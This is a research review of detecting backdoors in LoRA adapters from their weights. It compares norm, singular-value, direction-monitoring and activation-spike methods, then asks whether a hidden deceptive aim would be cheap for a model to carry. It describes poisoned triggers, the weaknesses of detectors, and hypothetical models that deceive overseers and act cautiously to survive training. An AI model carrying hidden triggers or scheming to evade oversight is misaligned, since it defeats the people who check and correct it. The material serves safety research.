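Someone who downloads an adapter from a public site has its weights but doesn't know the trigger, if there is one. If a backdoor changes the weights in a recognizable way, that person could detect it without running the model. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the same matrices by an amount that varies from run to run, so the backdoor's effect has to be distinguishable from that variation.

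### The spread of norms across an adapter

Lelle looked for such a mark in the adapters that label prompts as injections or benign. An adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each matrix $m$, Lelle divided the norm of the change by a factor that allows for the matrix's dimensions:

$$f_m = \frac{\lVert B_m A_m \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}.$$

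Lelle then tried 19 ways to summarize an adapter as a single number. The best was the standard deviation of $f_m$ across the 196 matrices, which is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

A common score for such a statistic is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the share of all pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter in which the poisoned adapter has the higher value, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance level. With 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters there are 120 pairs, and the poisoned adapter had the higher value in all of them, giving an AUC of 1.000. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would do this about once in 46,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation even though the statistic was chosen from 19 candidates.

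The margin was thin, however. The highest clean value was 1.052 and the lowest poisoned value 1.062, while the four clean values covered a range of 0.028 (all in units of $10^{-4}$). Lelle describes the gap as about an order of magnitude larger than the clean range, but by these figures it is about a third as large. A fifth clean adapter could easily have scored above the lowest poisoned one. The four clean adapters also differed only in their random seed, whereas published adapters vary widely in training data and settings.

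The statistic also seems to rise with poisoned examples whether or not they produce a backdoor. It was 1.101 for an adapter trained with 5 poisoned examples and 1.113 for one trained with 10, both well above the clean range. Yet the trigger never worked in the first adapter and worked 1.7 percent of the time in the second, no more often than in a clean adapter. The weights may move because the adapter is fitting examples that contradict the rest of its training data. Adding mislabeled prompts without a trigger to the training data would test this.

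### When the seed matters more than the poison

Lelle repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using the same data, trigger and rank. The table gives the standard deviation of $f_m$ in units of $10^{-5}$.

| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 10.24 to 10.52 (4 adapters) | 5.78 to 6.32 (4 adapters) |
| Poisoned adapters | 10.62 to 11.19 (30 adapters) | 5.73 to 6.42 (19 adapters) |
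| Average increase from poisoning | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

In the 7B model, poisoning raised the statistic's average by less than 1 percent, while two unpoisoned adapters could differ by 9 percent. The poisoned adapter had the higher value in only 49 of 76 pairs. None of the other 18 statistics did much better. The best had an AUC of 0.697 and detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

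The seed predicted the statistic better than the poisoning did. For adapters trained with seed 1, the statistic stayed between 5.73 and 6.00 regardless of the number of poisoned examples, while for those trained with seed 42 it stayed between 6.23 and 6.42.

A weaker backdoor doesn't explain the failure. Some of the 7B adapters were trained on only 3 or 5 poisoned examples, and their triggers rarely worked, which lowers the AUC somewhat. But the three trained on 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96 percent, compared with 31 percent for the smaller model, and they still averaged 6.13 on the statistic, the same as the clean average. The statistic changed less in these three adapters than in the smaller model, even though their backdoor worked better.

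On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the standard deviation barely distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones (AUC 0.556), but the average norm separated them perfectly. With only three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so perfect scores for a few out of 19 statistics are weak evidence.

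Thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. The cutoff from the rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, because the norms grow with the rank. Within each rank, the statistic still separated the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones. Using a separate cutoff for each rank is an easy fix, since published adapters normally come with a file that lists their rank, but someone first has to train clean adapters at that rank.

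Running the model was more reliable across models than examining its weights. Lelle put about 40 phrases in front of the test prompts and checked whether any changed the answers unusually often. A cutoff chosen on the 1.5B model also worked on the 7B and Llama models. But the test depends on including a phrase similar to the trigger. For a second trigger, made of common words, poisoned and clean adapters scored about the same when the test used a set of unrelated phrases.

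### The shape of the singular values

A backdoor could change how an adapter's singular values are distributed without changing its norm much. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested this on many more adapters, training 600 for each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they used, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters. All the adapters had rank 16 and changed only the four attention matrices in one late layer.

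They computed five statistics for each matrix. The norm and the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ measure size. Two others measure how concentrated the matrix is in a few directions. These are $\sigma_1$ as a share of the sum of all the singular values, and the entropy of all the singular values' shares, which is low when a few directions dominate. The fifth, kurtosis, is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the resulting 20 numbers into a probability, was trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. It then classified 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters per model without error.

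No single statistic was enough to recognize the change. The table gives the AUC for each statistic used alone, averaged over the four matrices. Either higher or lower values were taken to indicate the change, whichever worked better.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
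| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Norms did worst in this experiment and best in Lelle's. The choice of benign adapters probably explains much of the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight datasets, from school mathematics to programming, and norms presumably vary a lot between tasks. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task, so a small increase in norm was visible. In the 1.5B adapters, the entropy of the MLP changes was lower with poisoning and had an AUC of 0.917. This suggests that a backdoor does concentrate the change in a few directions to some extent, so Lelle goes too far in rejecting that idea.

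The perfect score covers a narrow range of cases. The new adapters used new seeds, but the classifier had already seen their two trigger types, poisoning rates and benign datasets. The benchmark description lists training datasets only for the benign adapters. If the poisoned ones shared a single source of ordinary text, the classifier could have learned to recognize that source. Zero false alarms among 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6 percent, which would mean hundreds of false alarms on a site with 10,000 benign adapters.

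The same study has more direct evidence that the strongest direction can hold the payload. In the Llama adapters, the researchers ranked the vocabulary by how much the strongest direction of the change to the attention output matrix promotes each token. They recorded the rank of the first token related to the payload word, or 21 if none was in the top 20. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.35 with 1 percent of the data poisoned, 9.59 with 3 percent and 4.75 with 5 percent. So a lightly poisoned adapter can differ from benign ones in its statistics even when its strongest direction contains no sign of the payload.

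### Directions instead of sizes

Two changes of the same size can point in different directions, so a method that uses directions can detect differences that a norm misses. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the singular value decomposition of the weight difference for the attention and MLP output matrices in each layer, and keep the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each matrix. They record the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction while the model processes ordinary prompts, then flag any prompt that produces a cosine outside that range.

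The false alarm rate has a simple bound. If $n-1$ ordinary prompts have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary prompt is equally likely to hold any place in the order of all $n$ values. It therefore sets a new maximum with probability $1/n$ and a new minimum with probability $1/n$. For $t$ directions,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

Monitoring 1,160 directions over 50,000 prompts gives a bound of about 4.6 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent, perhaps because a prompt that is unusual in one direction tends to be unusual in several.

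Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, planted by LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They state that the method flags 93 to 100 percent of triggered prompts, but in their results it flagged only 66.7 percent for a LoRA model with several triggers. They attribute this to trigger words that are also common in ordinary prompts. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the rate rose only to 69.7 percent, so the choice of words explains little of the gap.

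In one closely examined model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix of the fine-tuning change. A measure that depends mostly on the largest singular value, such as stable rank, would therefore have revealed little about this backdoor.

The directions also responded before the backdoors worked. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoor formed at around 250 training steps, but for two of the three trigger designs the method flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. Training may make a model sensitive to the trigger before it connects the trigger to the payload. Like Lelle's adapters with 5 and 10 poisoned examples, these models at step 100 showed signs of the poisoning without a working backdoor.

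A strong direction does not necessarily indicate a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to three widely used models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and found directions associated with mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. In a follow-up test with suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies and Llama in 6 percent, which confirmed the emoji finding. The weights therefore provide a list of candidate directions, but someone still has to run text through the model to find out what each one does. If the trigger never appears in that text, this testing won't reveal the backdoor.

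### Spikes inside the adapter

An adapter that stays separate from its model gives a defender a further place to look. In a rank-one adapter, the matrix $A$ reduces the layer's input to the single number $v \cdot x$, which should be large where the trigger appears. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor this intermediate result in adapters of higher rank. For each matrix that the adapter changes, which they call an insertion site, they compute

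$$s = M \log\!\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest activation over the prompt's tokens and $\bar a$ is the average. The score is high when the activation is strong and confined to a few tokens. Using 40 ordinary prompts, they select the 5 percent of sites where the score varies least, then reject any prompt whose average score over those sites is unusually high.

The evaluation used 75 adapters from a public collection of backdoors, covering five models and three kinds of payload. The method rejected 98.5 percent of triggered prompts and let 96.6 percent of ordinary ones through. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the cutoff would reject only about 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts. It rejected 3.4 percent, which shows that ordinary prompts produce large spikes fairly often.

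| Sites monitored | Triggered prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% that vary least | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 98.5% |
| First layer with an adapter | 48.2% | 98.9% |
| Last layer with an adapter | 12.4% | 98.3% |
| All sites | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Obidov and colleagues conclude that the backdoor signal is concentrated in a small subset of sites. Their selection rule doesn't show this, because it chooses sites that are quiet on ordinary prompts, regardless of how they respond to the trigger. Other sites may respond just as strongly but vary so much on ordinary text that the response is hard to see. A random 5 percent of sites caught more than half of the triggered prompts, which suggests that the trigger affects many sites. The experiment therefore measures how many sites are needed to detect the trigger. The feature experiments by Antoun and colleagues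 showed that a component can detect a trigger without controlling the payload.

All 75 adapters contained backdoors, so the results also don't show whether an honest adapter would produce similar spikes on an unusual phrase.

### A change smaller than the noise

The difference between a backdoored model and its original contains more than the backdoor. As a rough approximation,

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{task}} + \Delta W_{\text{seed}} + \Delta W_{\text{backdoor}},$$

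where the terms stand for what any run on the ordinary data would learn, what the seed happened to add and what the poison added. Training a clean model with a different seed and subtracting it removes most of the task term but leaves the noise from two seeds. In the 7B adapters, the effect of that noise on the spread of norms was about four times the effect of the poison.

A sizeable backdoor term can change the norm too little to distinguish from noise. If the backdoor term is perpendicular to the rest of the weight change and $\epsilon$ times as long, it multiplies the total norm by $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$. The 2.91 percent growth that Lelle measured in the MLP gate matrices of the 1.5B model would then correspond to an $\epsilon$ of 0.24, and the 0.77 percent growth in the same matrices of the 7B model, with 15 or more poisoned examples, would correspond to 0.12. These values are illustrations,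 not estimates of the backdoor's size, because the real terms may not be perpendicular and some of the growth may come from the ordinary task.

The methods deal with the noise by adding something for comparison.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect weights |
|---|---|
| Lelle's norm statistic | Clean adapters for the same model, task and rank |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier | Hundreds of labeled benign and poisoned adapters for each model |
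| Zhong and Raghunathan's directions | The original model, and ordinary prompts |
| Obidov and colleagues' spikes | The adapter as a separate file, its base model, and ordinary prompts |

Because of these requirements, most of the methods can't be applied to a backdoor planted in pretraining, such as Gaperon's, which has no clean original and no separate adapter. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the strongest directions from the finished weights, without subtracting those of an original model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

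## Does a small footprint mean a hidden disposition is cheap to carry?

In Lelle's 7-billion-parameter adapters, poisoning the training data shifted the weight statistics less than a new random seed did. If a change that small can hold a backdoor, a hidden aim might place almost no burden on a model, and there would be much less reason to hope that training would remove it as waste. But whether the aim is "cheap" depends on more than how many parameters it takes up, which is only part of the burden AI safety researchers consider in their long-running argument about whether training favors models with hidden aims.

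### Simplicity and speed

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that ordinary training would probably produce deceptive models, meaning models that behave well only to get through training. During training, such a model acts just like one that shares its developers' aims, so both fit the data equally well. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit just as well.

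Hubinger examined two such biases. A bias toward simplicity favors algorithms that take few bits to specify in the weights. A bias toward speed favors algorithms that need little computation when the model runs. For simplicity, he pictured a model as three parts whose description lengths $K$ add up:

$$K(\text{model}) = K(\text{knowledge of the world}) + K(\text{planning method}) + K(\text{goal}).$$

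Any capable model needs the first two parts, so he treated them as equal for all models and compared only the goals. A model that shares its developers' aims must store those aims, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can store a simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want to see, so its description stays short no matter how complicated their aims are.

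A preference for speed favors an honest model over a deceptive one, because a deceptive model must first reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do the assigned task well. When a listener suggested that this would make the model larger, Hubinger replied that it would only need more compute, because the extra understanding is in the activations and not in the weights. The extra compute did little to reassure him, though, because he expected developers to avoid training methods with a strong bias toward speed. He based this on an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit their training data did worst on new data. The forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues more hopefully that a well-tuned preference for speed could largely prevent deception in the case where training favors the simplest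 possible goal and deception preserves that goal.

A footprint's size is relevant to simplicity rather than speed, because adding a rank-one matrix to an existing one doesn't change the number of multiplications. Even a perfect measurement of footprints would therefore not affect the speed argument.

### Counting possible goals

A related argument is based on counting goals instead of bits. Belrose and Pope (2024) take it from *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, and try to refute it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A schemer is a model that deceives people into thinking it is aligned while planning to gain power for its own purposes. The argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to score highly without scheming, whereas many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme and score just as highly. More of the possible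 high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so training should produce a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version more convincing, in which the large number of ways to end up scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something about training rules it out.

Belrose and Pope respond that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ different functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet networks trained this way generalize to new problems.

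Commenters on the essay replied that the argument should count settings of the weights instead of functions. If a function fixes only $k$ of the $n$ bits in a network's weights, the other $n-k$ bits are free, and $2^{n-k}$ settings produce that function. A function that needs $\Delta$ fewer bits has $2^{\Delta}$ times as many settings. General rules are short, so this count avoids the absurd conclusion and predicts that networks generalize. It also turns the counting argument into a version of the simplicity argument, in which each extra bit a function needs halves its odds.

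Belrose and Pope think "simplicity" is too ambiguous to support such conclusions, and that what researchers know about inductive biases counts against scheming. They argue that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must switch behavior completely on a subtle cue. Backdoors show that networks can learn an abrupt switch when the training data reward it. Gaperon-8B, for example, switches language when it sees a nine-token trigger. But four of the five other orders of its Latin trigger words worked almost as well, which is roughly what a bias against abrupt switches would produce. Backdoors are much weaker evidence about long reasoning, because responding to a trigger phrase requires none.

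The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, makes a milder criticism. It starts with the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. The question has no single answer unless one knows how the chord is drawn, and the post argues that the same is true of counting an AI's possible goals. In the comments, its author says that such counts give some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

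The size of a footprint depends on how it is measured. If training favored changing few weights, it would heavily penalize a dense rank-one change, but if it favored low rank, it would barely penalize the same change. Poisoned training changed almost all of a Qwen model's weights to plant a backdoor that a direct edit planted by changing a tiny fraction of them, so training clearly doesn't favor changing few weights. This result doesn't show what training favors instead.

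### The inference in steps

The argument from small footprints to cheap hidden aims has three steps:

1. A tiny change to a model's weights is enough to give it a hidden conditional behavior.
2. A hidden disposition therefore takes up very few of the model's parameters.
3. Training pressure against a hidden disposition is therefore weak, because removing it would free up almost nothing.

The experiments support, within limits, the claim that a tiny change is enough to give a model a hidden conditional behavior. A steering vector of 3,840 numbers gave a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model a working trigger, and an edit to 6,144 weights did the same for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Every published size is an upper bound on the size needed, so better searches can only strengthen the claim. But the payloads in the smallest cases were single labels or letters, and the triggers were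 specific words or phrases. Extending the claim to hidden dispositions in general, and then to training pressure, needs more support.

### 36 kilobytes against 3.6 gigabytes

The rank-one change to one Gaperon-8B matrix has 18,432 free numbers, which take up 36 KB at 16 bits each. Judging whether that is small requires an estimate of how much an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. A common one comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on random sequences of 64 tokens, with a vocabulary of 2,048. As in the adapter tests by Tan and colleagues, a model can predict such sequences only by storing them. Each token carries 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. For $N$ sequences, the amount stored is

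$$\text{bits stored} = 704\,N - (\text{bits needed to encode the data using the trained model}).$$

The amount stored rose and then leveled off as the researchers added sequences, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Across models of 16 different shapes, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. At the researchers' summary figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB, and the 36 KB change is about one part in 100,000 of that.

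The arithmetic is right, but the estimate it relies on is rough. The largest models in the random-sequence tests had 20 million parameters, so applying the result to 8 billion extrapolates by a factor of 400. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues describe their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter as a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on another family of small transformers and got 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.83 with a slightly different fit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate of 2 bits, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li derived from invented facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4.

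The choice of numerator matters even more than the capacity figure.

| Size of the change | Size of the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 36 KB, one rank-one change at 16 bits per number | 3.6 GB, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1 to 100,000 |
| 36 KB, the same change | 0.8 GB, at 0.785 bits per parameter | 1 to 21,000 |
| 36 KB, the same change | 16 GB, the model's file at 16 bits per weight | 1 to 430,000 |
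| 4.6 KB, the same change at 2 bits per number | 3.6 GB | 1 to 780,000 |
| 6 MB, a rank-one adapter on every layer | 3.6 GB | 1 to 600 |

The ratio of 1 to 100,000 compares the change's file size with the model's information content. The change's share would be smaller if both were measured as file sizes or both as stored information. But the 36 KB change is a worked example, and no experiment has shown that it can hold a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary rank-one adapter changes every layer and has about 3 million parameters. That is still a small fraction of 1 percent of the model, so a simple backdoor takes up little of a large model in all of these cases.

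A hidden disposition takes up capacity that could have held something useful, and its share of capacity does not measure how much usefulness the model loses. Gaperon-8B trained on 4 trillion tokens, far more than it could memorize, so it has no empty space for a hidden disposition to fill. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize until they reach capacity and then start to replace stored examples with general patterns.

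By a rough estimate, this loss is very small. Suppose that doubling a model's parameters reduced its prediction error by 5 percent. Losing 18,432 of 8 billion parameters would then raise the error by less than 0.00002 percent, and the increase would still be tiny if the assumed 5 percent were several times larger. If a hidden disposition raises prediction error only by using up parameters, training has almost nothing to gain by removing it.

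### The payload was already in the model

A footprint measures what researchers had to add to a model that could already do most of the work. In terms of description length,

$$K(\text{model with backdoor}) \approx K(\text{model}) + K(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{model}),$$

where the last term is the description length of the backdoor given the model. A footprint estimates only that term. Gaperon's trigger ends up in ordinary French, partly through attention heads that the model also uses for French without a trigger, and the cost of learning French doesn't appear in the size of the implant.

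Pretraining can help a lot even when the added content has nothing to do with language. *Memorization for Good* (2023) trained GPT-2 to memorize random sequences of bytes by adjusting 1,000 free parameters, and the pretrained model succeeded within 1,000 passes over the data. A copy with random initial weights couldn't memorize messages efficiently with the same number of free parameters. The pretrained model also memorized news articles more easily than medical abstracts, and random words least easily. Whether 1,000 parameters are enough can therefore depend on what the rest of the network already does.

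So a tiny change to a network does not imply that the resulting disposition uses few parameters, because the change can trigger a behavior without containing everything that produces it. A measure of how much of the network a hidden disposition uses must also include the existing parts it relies on. In the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen backdoors, the circuits that could reproduce the payload alone had up to 64 times as many neurons as researchers had to disable to stop it.

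This objection has a good reply. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about lying, long-term planning, goals and how AI training works, and they must represent these things to predict that text. A scheming model might also need only a pointer, because pretraining has already built the rest. Hubinger's own account works this way. In one of his scenarios, training replaces a model's crude early goals with a pointer to something in its knowledge of the world. In the deceptive scenario, training merely extends those early goals into the long term, and the model uses the planning ability it already has.

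The reply implies that hidden aims take few bits to specify, but the same reasoning applies to honest ones. A model that knows what deception is presumably also knows what honesty and helpfulness are. If it represented a billion concepts, an index to any one of them would take 30 bits. Hubinger thinks that a pointer to what the developers really want is harder to get right, since it could easily end up pointing to what one person says or what is written on one computer. A deceptive model's goal doesn't have to match a particular target. Even if nearly any concept would serve as a deceptive model's goal and only one would serve as an honest model's, the deceptive model would need at most 30 fewer bits to specify its goal.

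Thirty bits is about a billionth of the 3.6 GB capacity. But if training chose among solutions strictly by description length, a 30-bit difference would make the shorter solution about a billion times as likely. The difference is therefore trivial if only capacity matters, but decisive if training works like a random draw weighted toward short descriptions. Hubinger assumes such a draw when he asks how many bits "underwater" we are, meaning how strongly training favors deceptive models by default. He thinks a disadvantage of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how developers train models. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

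Thirty bits is a lower limit on the information needed to connect a trigger to a behavior. The Gemma steering vector used 3,840 numbers to select a preference for risk and link it to a trigger. At the 2 bits per number that Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, this comes to about 7,700 bits. Training probably used far more bits than the task required, but nobody has measured how much of the difference was unnecessary.

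### Recognizing a phrase or judging a situation

A model can recognize a fixed trigger phrase from a few tokens. A model with a hidden aim has to detect something harder, such as whether anyone is checking its work or whether it could now act without anyone stopping it. The evidence may be spread over thousands of tokens, and developers may have planted some of it to mislead the model.

If a model already represents "this is a test" as a direction in its activations, a rank-one change can detect it as easily as it detects a fixed phrase, since the strength of the change is $v \cdot x$. Without such a direction, the change would also have to compute whether the input is a test, and the experiments with fixed phrases don't show how many parameters that would take. BadEdit was less successful with common words than with rare ones, which suggests the number could be large.

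Mistakes also matter more for a model with a real hidden aim. If a planted backdoor goes off on one in a thousand ordinary prompts, the researchers' results barely change. A deceptive model that revealed itself at the same rate in training would do so about a thousand times in a million tasks, and training could correct it each time. It would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of getting through a million tasks unnoticed. The footprint experiments can't detect errors that rare. Lelle found that clean accuracy stayed stable across ranks on 116 test prompts, but even a perfect score on 1,000 prompts is compatible with an error rate of about 0.3 percent. The size of a backdoor that stays hidden on nearly all prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the size of one hidden well enough to survive training.

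A model can pursue a hidden aim very cautiously by acting only on one overwhelming signal and otherwise behaving perfectly. This requires only a simple condition, and the model rarely makes mistakes, but it gives up most of its opportunities to pursue the aim. It may be hard to make a condition both simple and useful, and all the measured footprints are for simple conditions.

### Computation that a parameter count misses

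A language model of a given size performs the same multiplications for each token whatever its goals, so a hidden aim can't slow down a single step. But reasoning about whether to cooperate can take up room in the activations, and it has to share that room and a limited number of layers with reasoning about the task. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can also use more tokens. Neither effect depends on how many parameters hold the aim.

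Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per task and uses 20 of them to consider whether anyone is watching. Those tokens take 2 percent of its computation, while a 36 KB change takes a hundred-thousandth of its capacity, a share 2,000 times smaller. If developers reward short answers, or if the 20 tokens leave less room for the task, training would favor removing them. The comparison is rough, because equal shares of tokens and capacity don't affect the score equally, but it shows how a disposition could take almost no capacity to store and still use a noticeable share of the computation.

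In his talk, Hubinger suggests that a preference for short reasoning on each task might push a model to be honest on easy tasks, where deception is unnecessary extra work. On tasks that need a lot of reasoning anyway, deception may still be the easiest route, so the model might deceive on some inputs and not on others. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues more simply that deception slows a model down because it has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, but thinks this evidence against deception might be infinitesimal.

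Most backdoor experiments can't measure how much of a model's capacity a hidden disposition uses, because their payloads require no planning. The nearest case is *Sleeper Agents*, where learned reasoning about deception helped the bad behavior survive safety training in the largest models but not in the smallest. The small models may have lacked the capacity for the extra reasoning, but the experiment didn't test this.

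### What training pushes against

The step from few parameters to weak pressure assumes that training pushes against a disposition in proportion to its size. Some kinds of pressure don't work that way. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which moves the weight to reduce prediction error, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. For ordinary abilities, the gradient offsets the decay and keeps the weights in place. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in training, no gradient offsets the decay, so after $t$ steps the backdoor's strength falls to roughly $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of what it was. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, about 37 percent is left after 100,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 500,000.

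This formula doesn't include the backdoor's size, so a backdoor of 6,000 weights fades as fast as one of 6 billion. It stops working when the boost it gives the payload falls below the normal answer's lead. Whether it survives depends on its initial strength and how much training follows. Fine-tuning runs are often short, which may be one reason backdoors survive them.

In a deceptive model of the kind Hubinger describes, the hidden aim is the reason the model behaves well in training. Removing the aim without replacing it would make the model perform worse, so gradient descent would preserve it rather than let it decay. Hubinger adds that once a model is deceptive, its score no longer depends on which long-term goal it has. Only regularization would then still act on the content of the goal. A dormant backdoor is a poor analogy for this case because performance in ordinary training does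 not depend on it.

Training pressure on a disposition can also be strong when the disposition is tiny, if it ever affects the training score. In a simplified picture, training searches for the shortest total description, which is the length of the solution plus the length of the training data encoded with its help. For Gaperon-8B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, storing a hidden disposition in 37,000 bits would add as much length as raising the average prediction error by about a hundred-millionth of a bit per token. Real training isn't an exact search of this kind, but the comparison suggests that a very slight effect on ordinary behavior could matter more than the storage.

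Training can correct a wrong goal with a small number of examples that expose it, regardless of how few parameters the goal takes up. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls a 2023 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in which a game-playing program learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A hidden aim is harder to correct because it may not show in the data. Hubinger also warns that if developers catch a model deceiving them and train against it, the easiest change may be to make the model more careful about when to act. Tightening the condition in this way could change fewer parameters than removing the aim.

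### Solutions that exist but that training doesn't find

Researchers who implant a backdoor choose the payload, reward it directly and often search for the smallest change that works. Ordinary training doesn't aim for a backdoor. A small footprint shows that a small change to the model can create one, but not that ordinary training would make that change.

A small distance to a bad network, in the space of possible weights, is very weak evidence about the chance of ending up with one. Belrose and Pope illustrate this with networks that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained to fit their training data while failing on new data, by adding a term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training examples correctly and did no better than chance on new ones. Many of them were close to the good solutions that ordinary training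 finds. In the example that Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training passed among many of these bad networks, each with under 53 percent accuracy on new data, and ended at a solution with 98.5 percent accuracy.

The analogy between deceptive models and networks that fail on new data has a weakness. Networks that fail on new data do badly on the same kind of input they were trained on, and training may avoid them because it favors general rules. A deceptive model would follow general rules on all such inputs and behave differently only in situations that never appear in training, so a bias toward general rules might not make training any less likely to produce it.

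Training would also need a path to the hidden aim. In the implanting experiments, examples of the payload created a gradient toward it from the start, as in Lelle's adapters, where 25 mislabeled prompts were enough. An aim that nobody trained for would have to improve the score, or at least not reduce it, at each stage of its development. Hubinger thinks that extending a model's goals into the long term is a short, easy step that would improve performance at once, provided the model already understands its training well enough to see the advantage of playing along. Measuring the size of an implant doesn't test this claim. Even if scheming needed only a pointer of a few thousand bits, the important question would be whether the intermediate stages, with half a pointer or half an understanding of training, score better than the nearby honest model.
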